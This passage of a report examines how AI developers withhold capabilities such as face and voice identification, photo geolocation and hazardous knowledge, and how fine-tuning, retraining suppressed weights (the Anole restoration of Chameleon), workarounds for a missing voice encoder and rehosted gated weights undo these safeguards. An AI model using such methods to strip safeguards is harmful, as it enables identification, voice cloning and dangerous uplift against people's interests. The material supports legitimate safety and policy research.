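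The accuracy figure matters more because a wrong name doesn't identify anyone. Suppose the model answers 2% of independent attempts and a tenth of its answers are correct (an invented figure). The user would need about 350 attempts for an even chance of getting the right name. Those attempts would produce about seven answers, most of them wrong, and the user would have no easy way to tell which one to believe.

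OpenAI did not say how large its test was, so the true accuracy could be somewhat above zero, for the same statistical reason as with its voice check.

### What blind users lost

Be My Eyes began testing its GPT-4V tool, Be My AI, with nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people. By September 2023 the group had grown to 16,000 and was requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers repeatedly asked what they, the people they met and people in social media posts looked like, information a sighted person gets by looking around a room or in a mirror.

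The tool described people at first, but OpenAI disabled this feature during the test. The Decoder reports that OpenAI blurred faces before the model processed them, though the model still described the surroundings. Blurring is harder to get around than a trained refusal because no prompt can make the model describe a face it hasn't received. But blurring also hides a smile, a beard, or whether someone is looking at the camera.

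OpenAI began working on a compromise after receiving what it called "many impassioned comments" from testers. Be My AI would describe faces and people without naming them. One tester had written about the value of hearing descriptions of relatives, including some who had died. The tester already knew who the relatives were, so a description without a name could provide most of what they wanted. Such a description would help much less when a blind person wanted to know which colleague had just walked in.

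Blind users also have a particular reason to want a cautious model, because they would have difficulty catching a wrong name. Testers found that the model sometimes made basic mistakes with great confidence, and one reported that it had described a menu item that did not exist.

OpenAI said it hoped eventually to let blind people identify others as sighted people do. It asked whether blind users should get special consideration but did not settle the question. A trusted-access programme could provide this, but applicants might have to prove a disability. The programme also would not obtain consent from the people in the photographs.

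### Recognising speakers

A voice can identify a person, just as a face can, so OpenAI applied a similar rule to GPT-4o's audio input. The company was most concerned about private people, obscure recordings of public figures, and surveillance.

GPT-4o may identify a person from the words in a recording, but not from the voice. It may answer if the words explicitly identify the speaker or are a famous quotation. It should attribute the opening of the Gettysburg Address to Abraham Lincoln even when an unknown person reads it, but decline to name a celebrity who says an ordinary sentence.

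In OpenAI's tests, the released GPT-4o failed on about one in six of the requests it was allowed to answer. The GPT-4V card gave no comparable figure for harmless questions about photographs of people, so its 98% refusal rate doesn't show how much legitimate help users lost.

### Famous faces, name tags and context

OpenAI asked in 2023 whether models should identify public figures, such as the mathematician Alan Turing, from their pictures. A model allowed to name only public figures would still have to recognise a person before it could decide whether to name them. It might also mistake a private person for a celebrity they resemble.

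A general model mostly recognizes famous faces, so a refusal mainly blocks relatively harmless identifications. Private people are protected largely because the model can't recognize them. That protection disappears if a user supplies a labelled photograph for comparison, so it matters that OpenAI's rule also covers questions about whether two pictures show the same person.

GPT-4o seems to have followed that part of the rule strictly. *MMPB* (2025), a study of how well models adapt to individual users, found that GPT-4o would answer "Unknown" when asked whether a certain person was in a picture, even when given a labelled photograph of that person. When asked why, it gave its safety training and privacy law as the reasons. A model's account of its own training is weak evidence, but these answers fit OpenAI's published rule. The refusals also have a drawback, since a user might want help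 finding a relative in a family album.

Name tags are easier in principle, because the model can take the name from a readable badge without recognising the face, much as GPT-4o may use a name spoken in a recording. Partial clues are harder. A football shirt may show only a club and a number, but together with the year of the match they can identify one player.

A model can also withhold a person's name and still speculate about them. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) describes a model that refused to identify someone in costume but offered to discuss the scene, and guessed at a fictional character and a themed event. Those guesses were probably harmless, but similar ones about a school uniform or a workplace could help a stranger find someone.

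### How well newer models identify and match people

Some models will name people freely but are bad at it. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested InternVL3.5, a family of open-weight models, on four pictures each of six celebrities. The version with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) gave these results:

| Person | Correct name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 4 | 0 | 0 |
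| Donald Trump | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cristiano Ronaldo | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lionel Messi | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| J-Hope (of the band BTS) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Jimin (of the band BTS) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 2 |

The model gave a name for 22 of the 24 pictures, but 13 of the names were wrong. A test that counted only correct identifications would miss those 13 errors.

Matching two photographs doesn't require the model to know either person. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured matching by the equal error rate, the error rate when a model is set to be equally likely to match two different people and to reject two pictures of the same person. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another open model, had a rate of about 10% on a test that often provided several pictures per person, and about 35% on a second test. Guessing would give 50%. Even at 10%, comparing one face with 1,000 strangers would produce about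 100 false matches, so this model would be a poor tool for searching a crowd.

Models do better when they can combine a face with other information. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written description. The models had to connect scattered details, such as a face, a name and an address, to the right person. The paper reports that 60% of widely used models could do this, with up to 80% accuracy. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, scored 0.874 out of 1 overall.

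The scores count refusals as failures, so they reflect both a model's skill and how often it refuses. Sun and colleagues found that the models' safeguards were inconsistent across languages, kinds of information and levels of sensitivity. The test gave the models the information they had to link together, so success on it doesn't mean that they could name a stranger from a single photograph.

### Locating a photograph

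A photograph can reveal where someone lives without showing a face. OpenAI did not include questions about location among those GPT-4V should refuse for pictures of people. It noted that identifying where a picture was taken was useful for finding a place but could expose someone who didn't want to be found. It was somewhat reassured that the model usually could not locate a picture more precisely than the city.

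That limit did not last. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) introduced DoxBench, which tests how well models can work out where a photo was taken, using the kinds of photos that could endanger someone. The paper distinguishes the risk to a person whose photo reveals where they were from the risk to a household whose home appears in a photo, with or without people. The second risk lasts longer because a household can't easily move.

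*Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) summarises how accurately OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, located pictures. Without outside tools, o3 identified the right metropolitan area for 99% of users' pictures. Its median error was 5.46 km, so half of its guesses were closer than that. With tools such as web search, its median error was 1.09 km on a set of pictures of people at private homes. The two sets of pictures differed, so the tools may not explain the whole improvement.

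A circle with a radius of 1.09 km covers about 3.7 square kilometres, which in a city could contain thousands of homes. A guess that close is usually not enough to find a stranger's home, but it could be enough for someone who already knows what the house looks like. The models on sale in late 2026 are generally much more capable than o3, so these figures may understate what they can do.

Results also depend on the words that accompany a picture. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested models on photographs from South Korea and found that all of them struggled with the image alone. When captions gave explicit clues, the best models placed more than 45% of the pictures within 1 km of their true location. A safeguard that examines only the picture would miss much of this risk.

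A ban on locating photographs would also stop travellers from finding a place they had seen in a picture and journalists from checking where a news photograph was taken. *Not Where You Think* (2026) instead explores using the same reasoning ability to find and reduce the clues to where a picture was taken, which a user could do before posting it.

A model can identify people from text alone, so a rule about faces or voices won't prevent all identification. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents tried to work out who had written a set of anonymised online posts. In one result that *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization* cites, agents linked accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles with 55% recall at 90% precision, while older methods had almost no recall.

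### Biometric law

Privacy laws give developers another reason to train a model not to identify people. Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company needs a person's written consent before it collects their voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. People can sue companies that break the rule, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over software that suggested names for people in photographs.

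The EU's AI Act bans companies from building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also tightly restricts live face recognition by police in public places. It classes many other systems for identifying people at a distance as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The EU's data protection law also restricts the use of biometric data to identify people.

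It is less clear how these rules apply to a general chatbot. The AI Act defines remote identification partly by comparison with a reference database, and a model that recognises a film star from its training has no such database in the usual sense. A developer whose model refuses to identify people is less likely to have to settle that question in court.

### Face recognition in Meta's smart glasses

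Meta has considered moving in the opposite direction. It shut down Facebook's face recognition system in 2021 and deleted more than a billion face records, according to Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*. But in February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature called Name Tag for its camera glasses. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* reports that an internal document proposed introducing it at a conference for blind people before offering it to the public.

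EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, asked federal and state regulators to block the plan. In June, WIRED reported that Meta had put code for the feature into a phone app that people had installed on more than 50 million phones. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) explains how the system was meant to work:

1. One AI model would detect a face in a picture from the glasses.
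2. A second would crop the picture around it.
3. A third would turn the face into a biometric signature.
4. The app would compare the signature with a database on the user's phone and alert the wearer to a match.

Meta removed nearly all of the code the day after WIRED's report. It called the feature "purely exploratory" and said it had made no final decision.

Training a chatbot to refuse would not restrain a system like this, because separate software would match the faces. The main restriction would be who is in the database. In July, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said the aim was to help users recognise people they know, without a central database of faces. According to *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026), Bosworth called this the most common request from blind users and said veterans with brain injuries had asked for something similar.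 Be My AI's compromise left out a similar capability.

A database of acquaintances resembles a short list of approved voices, since the software doesn't have to name anyone outside it. But the glasses must measure a face to check whether it is in the database, so they would also process the faces of strangers who had not consented. WIRED found that the app would have stored pictures and signatures of faces it didn't recognise. Deleting these immediately would reduce the risk, but might not satisfy a law that requires consent before collection.

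Meta has continued to explore the technology. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes an August patent for a system that would identify people and assemble video highlights of an evening, though a patent doesn't commit Meta to selling the product.

Opposition to smart glasses has grown since then. *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026) reports more bans and investigations. In October, US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta about its camera glasses and gave it until 25 November to respond, according to *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026).

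In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, published by the American think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) argues against restrictions aimed specifically at the glasses. The article recommends using existing laws against misuse and passing a comprehensive federal privacy law. This would preserve helpful uses, including those that blind people have requested. But laws against stalking or harassment usually apply only after someone has misused the glasses, and a bystander may never learn that a stranger's glasses identified them.

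## Leaving a capability out of the weights, and restoring it by fine-tuning

GPT-4V still knew the faces it refused to name. A developer can go further and try to release weights that lack a skill, so that no prompt can bring it out. There are three ways to do this:

- never teach the model the skill, by leaving out practice tasks or text on the subject;
- teach the skill, then suppress it by changing the weights before release;
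- publish the model without a component that the skill depends on.

In each case, the user sees a model that can't do the task, but the cases differ in how much someone has to put back to restore the skill.

### Two Claude models without cyber training

Anthropic has used a mild form of the first method. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company chose not to train Claude Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5, on cybersecurity tasks. Deleting everything about security from the training data would be a stronger measure, but it would also make a model worse at writing safe code.

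Opus 5 was nevertheless much better at hacking than Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested both without safeguards and compared them with Mythos 5:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox, in 250 attempts | 22 (8.8%) | 131 (52.4%) | 221 (88.4%) |
| Complete exploits for Chrome's V8 engine, in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Attacks with many stages on simulated networks | 24.4% solved | 33.7% solved | 47.0% solved |

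Anthropic avoided cyber training for both Opus models, so such training can't explain the sixfold rise in Firefox exploits between them. The company attributes the rise to general improvement. This is plausible because writing an exploit takes skill at reading code, planning, and trying again after a failure, all of which a good programming assistant needs.

The omission may still have had some effect. On Anthropic's test with fully updated open-source programs, Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but completed 4 full exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Finding a flaw is close to ordinary debugging, which Anthropic wants its models to do well. Turning the flaw into an attack is more specialised, so leaving out cyber tasks would probably matter more there. However, Mythos 5 is the stronger model overall and might have been ahead at exploits anyway. To separate the two explanations,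 Anthropic would have to train two versions of the same model, one with cyber tasks and one without.

Leaving out the training did not keep Opus 5's hacking skills low enough for Anthropic to rely on that alone, and the company also added classifiers around the model.

### Filtering the training data

A more thorough method is to filter out text about a subject before pretraining. This is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and it gives the model most of its knowledge.

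O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for biology that could help someone make a weapon. It worked in three steps:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject.
2. Simple software searched the training data for those terms and flagged the documents that contained at least two, about 8% of the total.
3. The strong version of the filter deleted everything flagged. A weaker version, used for the last part of the training data, passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept the ones it judged harmless.

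The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version. Their performance in unrelated subjects did not decline.

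The main experiment tested whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge. The researchers trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). The filtered models resisted this training far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. In earlier studies, those safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps.

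The team also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. This quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text, but it restored no dangerous knowledge to the filtered models. The results presumably differed because circuit breaking only obstructs knowledge that remains in the weights, while the filtered models had little such knowledge to recover.

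The filtered models could still use information in a prompt, and did well on a test of 1,000 questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. An AI agent with a search tool might find such passages by itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could read the passage too, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker for a model that can combine many passages into a plan, an ability the test did not measure. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied passages, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

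This weakness could be useful on a company's own servers. The company could train one model without the dangerous text and connect it to a library of restricted documents only when a verified customer is using it.

The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping an attacker would have to correct the errors first. They found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering, and in many cases it raised the filtered models' scores on the test. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

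### What it costs to undo a filter

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a fine-tuning run of ten thousand steps takes about 10 hours on a single high-end AI chip, which costs about $50 at $5 an hour. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model, which not everyone does.

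Even this amount of resistance is in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that a change to the weights that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers the same can erase or reverse the filtered model's measured advantage. The attacks, each run three times, were much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so they don't show how the models would compare after 10,000 steps. But they do show that a developer can't infer how long a model will resist fine-tuning just from what its training data left out.

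Models built for biology give a clearer test, because researchers can train a filtered and an unfiltered version at modest cost. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers of several open models have left out data on viruses, fearing that someone could use the models to design a dangerous virus.

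One of these is Evo 2, a model trained on DNA data that excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. An earlier study found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on such genomes improved some of its risky skills. But the study had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it could not show how much of the lost ability had come back.

Maiwald and colleagues filled this gap by training their own models, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filter worked as intended at first. In the largest model, it lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124, while predictions for other proteins barely changed. But most of the loss was in one family of viruses, the retroviruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families.

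The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had left out, which restored nearly all the missing performance. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 in chip time. By a common rule of thumb (six calculations per parameter per token), the fine-tuning took less than half a percent of the computation used to train that model originally. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse at other proteins, but the loss was far smaller than the gain.

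Restoring a capability takes more computing power in bigger models. For one group of viral proteins, it took about ten times as much at 650 million parameters as at 150 million, and at least three times as much again at 3 billion. If this trend continued, undoing a filter on a very large model could become expensive, though its owner would also need costly equipment just to run it.

### Stronger filters

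A filter has to be thorough because models can learn from small amounts of text. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from occasional French quotations in the English documents it was trained on. But removing every document that contains a dangerous sentence would also delete a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98% but a precision of 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

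In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, so that a model could still learn from the rest of a document. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real dangerous skills. Their largest filtered model did about as well as guessing on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. An unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text equally well. When they filtered whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth.

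Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. They also tested the common worry that a model ignorant of a subject can't recognise questions it should refuse. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

It may be possible to make relearning even harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text but regularly interrupted the training to push the models away from medical knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the same ratio applied to the $50 attack on *Deep Ignorance*, the cost would rise to about $1,000, which might deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. The result may also not carry over from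 a small model to a large one.

In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still listed training data selection and resistance to harmful fine-tuning as unsolved problems.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering leaves the developer with a model that can't help anyone with the subject, including vaccine researchers. A company that wants to sell them a version that knows the subject has to train a second model, which is extremely expensive at the largest sizes. Some AI researchers have therefore tried to store what a model learns about a subject in one part of the network, which the developer can keep for verified customers and remove for everyone else.

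Normally, each piece of training text can change any of a model's weights. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of the weights for biology and let text labelled as biology change only those. When training was over, they set the reserved weights to zero. They tested this on a model with 254 million parameters that had learned from English Wikipedia, then measured how much fine-tuning it took to bring the biology back:

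| Method of removal | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Removable weights | 92 million tokens |

Deleting the removable weights made the capability as hard to restore by fine-tuning as the strictest filter did, and the model lost less knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The method needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge.

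In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once, giving a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Each module can be on or off, so a single training run gives 16 combinations. A security company could get the cybersecurity module without the virology one. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, turning a module off left the model with about as little knowledge of that subject as a model trained on filtered data.

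Both methods tolerate labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a virology paper, the whole model learns from it. But once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it tends to absorb what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers too, so removing the module also removes that knowledge. Roland and colleagues tested this by labelling only half of the training data. With the modules off, their model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, while the filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

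There is less evidence on how this second method holds up against fine-tuning. The attack used only half a million tokens, about 1/600 as many as in *Deep Ignorance*, and the researchers expect a larger attack to restore some of the knowledge. They also acknowledge that some skills may be too entangled with others to separate. Anthropic's experience with Opus 5 suggests that hacking is one of them, because much of it depends on general programming. Virology is probably easier to separate, since it relies more on facts that a model rarely needs for other tasks.

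### How Chameleon got its pictures back

The Chameleon weights that Meta published in 2024 still contained the ability to generate images, although it seemed at first to have been left out because the published version could only take images as input.

Meta trained Chameleon on both text and pictures, which the model treats as sequences of tokens. To write or draw, the model uses a final layer of weights to score every token it could produce next, with one set of weights for each token. A separate program then converts the picture tokens into an image.

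The public model could describe pictures accurately, so the researchers who restored the feature inferred that most of the network was working and looked at the final layer. Their later account, *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models* (ICLR Blogposts), describes abnormal values in that layer's weights for picture tokens, as if someone had added noise to them. The weights for words were normal.

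The team therefore left the rest of the model alone and retrained only the weights for picture tokens. *ANOLE* gives the figures:

- 5,859 pictures;
- fewer than 40 million parameters, out of about 7 billion;
- around 30 minutes on eight AI chips.

The resulting model, Anole, could make pictures and mix them with text. As the team warned, it had no safety training for images, so the restored image generation lacked any safeguards Meta might have put on an official version.

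In a follow-up experiment, the researchers started again from Meta's version and fine-tuned it on just four pictures of faces. The new model could also draw camels, dogs, valleys and wine glasses, which it must have learned from Meta's original training. Adding more than 100,000 pictures brought only limited improvement, and the model still often failed to follow parts of its instructions, such as a request to show someone holding a guitar. Retraining the final layer could restore abilities the model already had, but could add very little to them.

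Suppression of this kind is therefore a much weaker barrier than filtering. Restoring filtered knowledge requires a large amount of text on the subject, whereas the Anole team needed only a few ordinary pictures.

### Speech models without voice copying

Developers of speech models have tried the third method, leaving out a component. A model that copies voices usually has one part that turns a recording into numbers describing the voice, and another that generates speech from those numbers. Without the first part, the model can generate speech only in voices whose numbers the developer supplies.

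The French company Mistral released Voxtral, an open-weight speech model, without the part that encodes voice recordings. Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* lists 20 preset voices. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* explains that the software stops with an error if a user supplies a recording of someone else, because the encoder is missing. OpenAI similarly limits ChatGPT to a short list of voices, but Voxtral runs on the user's own computer, where Mistral can't stop anyone from looking for a replacement encoder.

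A guide summarised on daily.dev soon reported a way to work out the numbers for a recording without the missing part. This takes considerably more skill than uploading a recording, but if one person publishes a working tool, others can copy voices without understanding how it works.

Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, made a similar choice in July 2025. It released a speech model that could speak in any voice from a 10-second sample, but "to prevent abuse" it withheld the part that processes the sample (Kyutai, 2025). Kyutai said it wanted to make sure people's voices were copied only with their consent. It offered hundreds of ready-made voices instead and invited people to donate their own.

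Six months later, the laboratory itself released Pocket TTS, a model that can copy voices. According to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*, it can imitate the voice in any audio sample when it runs on the user's own machine. It has only 100 million parameters, so it can run on an ordinary computer processor. Kyutai put the voice-copying weights behind an access gate and published a version without voice copying for everyone else.

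The gate restricted access only briefly, because the model's licence allows people to redistribute it. A software project called OpenEnsemble has posted a copy of the voice-copying weights so that its users can install them without passing Kyutai's gate. The terms of use still forbid copying a voice without the speaker's consent, but nothing in the software enforces them. To keep control of the weights, Kyutai would have had to withhold them, as it did with the earlier model.

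### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Fine-tuning a hosted model can also weaken its trained refusals, even though the customer never receives the weights. The developer has three main defences.

The developer can screen the training examples and reject a set that teaches the model to obey harmful requests, but harmless examples can also undo a safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which no reasonable screen would reject, was enough to disable circuit breaking.

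Before letting the customer use the altered model, the developer can therefore also check whether it still refuses a standard set of harmful requests. This catches damage to the safety training, whatever caused it, as long as the test covers the affected subjects. If the model fails, the developer can withhold it or repeat the safety training.

Finally, the developer can decline to offer fine-tuning for its most capable models. This is the safest choice, but then a hospital or law firm can't adapt the best model to its own documents. A compromise is to offer fine-tuning only for models that would do little harm even if they lost their refusals, much as Anthropic uses an older model to answer risky requests.

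Filtering a subject out of the model's original training data would make it easier to detect customers trying to restore the capability by fine-tuning. A customer can remove a refusal by fine-tuning on data that looks innocent, but to restore missing knowledge they would have to upload a large collection of text on the forbidden subject, which is hard to disguise.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

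A company that publishes a model's weights has none of these defences after release, so it has to find out beforehand what fine-tuning could do. OpenAI did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked the larger model before releasing it.

They imagined an attacker with expert staff, data on dangerous subjects and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then played that role, using OpenAI's training methods. In the first stage, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, with no loss of general ability. In the second stage, they tried to make the model as good as possible at biology and hacking.

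The attack made a large difference in biology, partly because it removed the model's refusals. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it always declined to answer, while the altered version did better than human experts. The altered version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task.

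The attack achieved very little in hacking. The model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. After practising on 264 hacking puzzles, it improved slightly on professional-level ones, but the gain could be due to chance. Without hints, it failed every time on simulated company networks. The researchers found that most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising ideas too early, and had little to do with security.

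This fits with what Anthropic found a year later. Extra cyber training did little for gpt-oss, which had limited general ability, and a lack of cyber training did not hold back Opus 5, which had high general ability. Both results suggest that a developer can't control a model's hacking skill mainly by changing how much it practices hacking in training.

OpenAI based its decision on two comparisons. It first compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, its own hosted model, which it had rated below the High level of risk. The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on nearly every internal test. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either subject even after the attack. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open models that people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored about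 as well as gpt-oss, so OpenAI expected the release to add only a little risk.

The researchers also checked the effect of filtering. OpenAI had removed some harmful material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets. But when the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had received the full amount, they found no clear difference in biology. This suggests that partial filtering, which is much weaker than the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*, has little effect.

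The method has several gaps, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. They did not try giving the model the documents that the filter had removed, the attack that worked on the filtered biology models. Their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, so a real attacker might do better. They also warn against relying too much on comparisons with existing open models, because many releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. The test also used 2025 techniques, and people will still have access to the weights when better techniques are available.

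Even so, a developer learns much more from this approach than from measuring how often the released model refuses. Judged by its refusal rate, gpt-oss would have looked very safe, but its refusals were the easiest safeguard to remove.

### Effort needed to undo each gate

The figures below come from models of very different sizes, so they give only a rough idea of how the methods compare.

| Gate | Tested on | What it took to undo |
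|---|---|---|
| No practice tasks | Claude Opus 5 | No attack: hacking skill rose with general ability |
| Trained refusal | gpt-oss, larger model | A short round of further training, which cut refusals to nearly 0% |
| Disabled output weights | Chameleon, 7 billion parameters | 5,859 pictures and about 30 minutes on eight chips; four pictures partly worked |
| Missing voice encoder | Voxtral | A technical workaround, according to an outside guide |
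| Access gate on voice-copying weights | Pocket TTS | Downloading a copy from another page |
| Unlearning after training | Wikipedia model, 254 million parameters | 13 million tokens of text |
| Removable weights | Wikipedia model, 254 million parameters | 92 million tokens of text |
| Filtered text | *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 305 million tokens, for under $100 |
| Filtered viral proteins | Protein model, 3 billion parameters | The missing data and $47 to $79 of chip time |
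| Filtering plus suppression during training | Medical test model, 1 billion parameters | More than 20 times as much text as for filtering alone |

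## Whether withholding features reduces harm

Blocking a request may not prevent any harm. Someone who can't get ChatGPT to copy a voice may give up, or may install a free program and copy the voice anyway. Developers' tests measure how often people get past the restrictions, but not what people do when they can't.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models:

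1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The same reasoning applies to gates, because a gate can prevent at most the harm that the capability would have added. Unlike uplift, marginal risk takes defences into account. For example, a model might help criminals write better phishing emails but add little harm if spam filters catch them.

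Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of people using open models to find software flaws to be low, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They considered the marginal risk from sexual images of real people to be considerable, because someone with technical skill could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and people without that skill could then use it.

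The first answer was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models can now write working exploits by themselves, which puts that assumption in doubt.

### A formula for harm prevented

A simple formula combines the strength of a gate with the availability of substitutes:

share of harm prevented = share of misuse attempts stopped × share of stopped users who find no working substitute

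If a gate stops 90% of attempts, and 30% of the people it stops find no substitute, it prevents 27% of the harm. Other invented figures show how much the second share matters:

| Attempts stopped | Stopped users without a substitute | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 27% |
| 99% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% |

When people can easily get a capability elsewhere, blocking 99% of attempts to use it instead of 90% prevents very little additional harm. Blocking only half of attempts prevents more harm if the capability is hard to find elsewhere.

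The formula assumes that a substitute works as well as the original. If people who switch can do only half as much harm with the substitute, the gate in the first row prevents 90% × (30% + 70% × ½), or 58.5%, of the harm.

Measuring success by the share of misusers stopped treats all misusers as equally dangerous. Suppose that 99 amateurs would each cause one unit of harm and one expert group would cause 99 units. If withholding a feature stops every amateur but the expert group finds a substitute, it has stopped 99% of the misusers but prevented only half of the harm.

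### Substitutes for copying voices and editing pictures

Voice-copying tools are easy to find elsewhere. Kyutai's Pocket TTS can copy a voice on an ordinary computer, and in 2025 Consumer Reports found four commercial services that let users copy a voice after little more than ticking a box. So OpenAI's restrictions probably do little to stop a fraudster who is willing to look for another tool. They may still deter people who would copy a voice only if ChatGPT offered the feature.

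Other tools for sexual image editing have also existed for years. Kapoor and colleagues mention a Telegram bot that had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. They noted that many open image models could run on a phone or laptop, and concluded that it was generally not feasible to stop such models from spreading. They thought it more practical to act against models tailored to this use and against the distribution of the images.

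Blocking a convenient feature may prevent a lot of casual abuse, even when determined abusers have other tools. Grok's output rose about fourteenfold when editing a stranger's photograph became as easy as writing a reply on X, and many of the people using it had probably never installed an image model. The output counts don't measure how many users switched to another tool after X imposed its ban.

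### Substitutes for hacking

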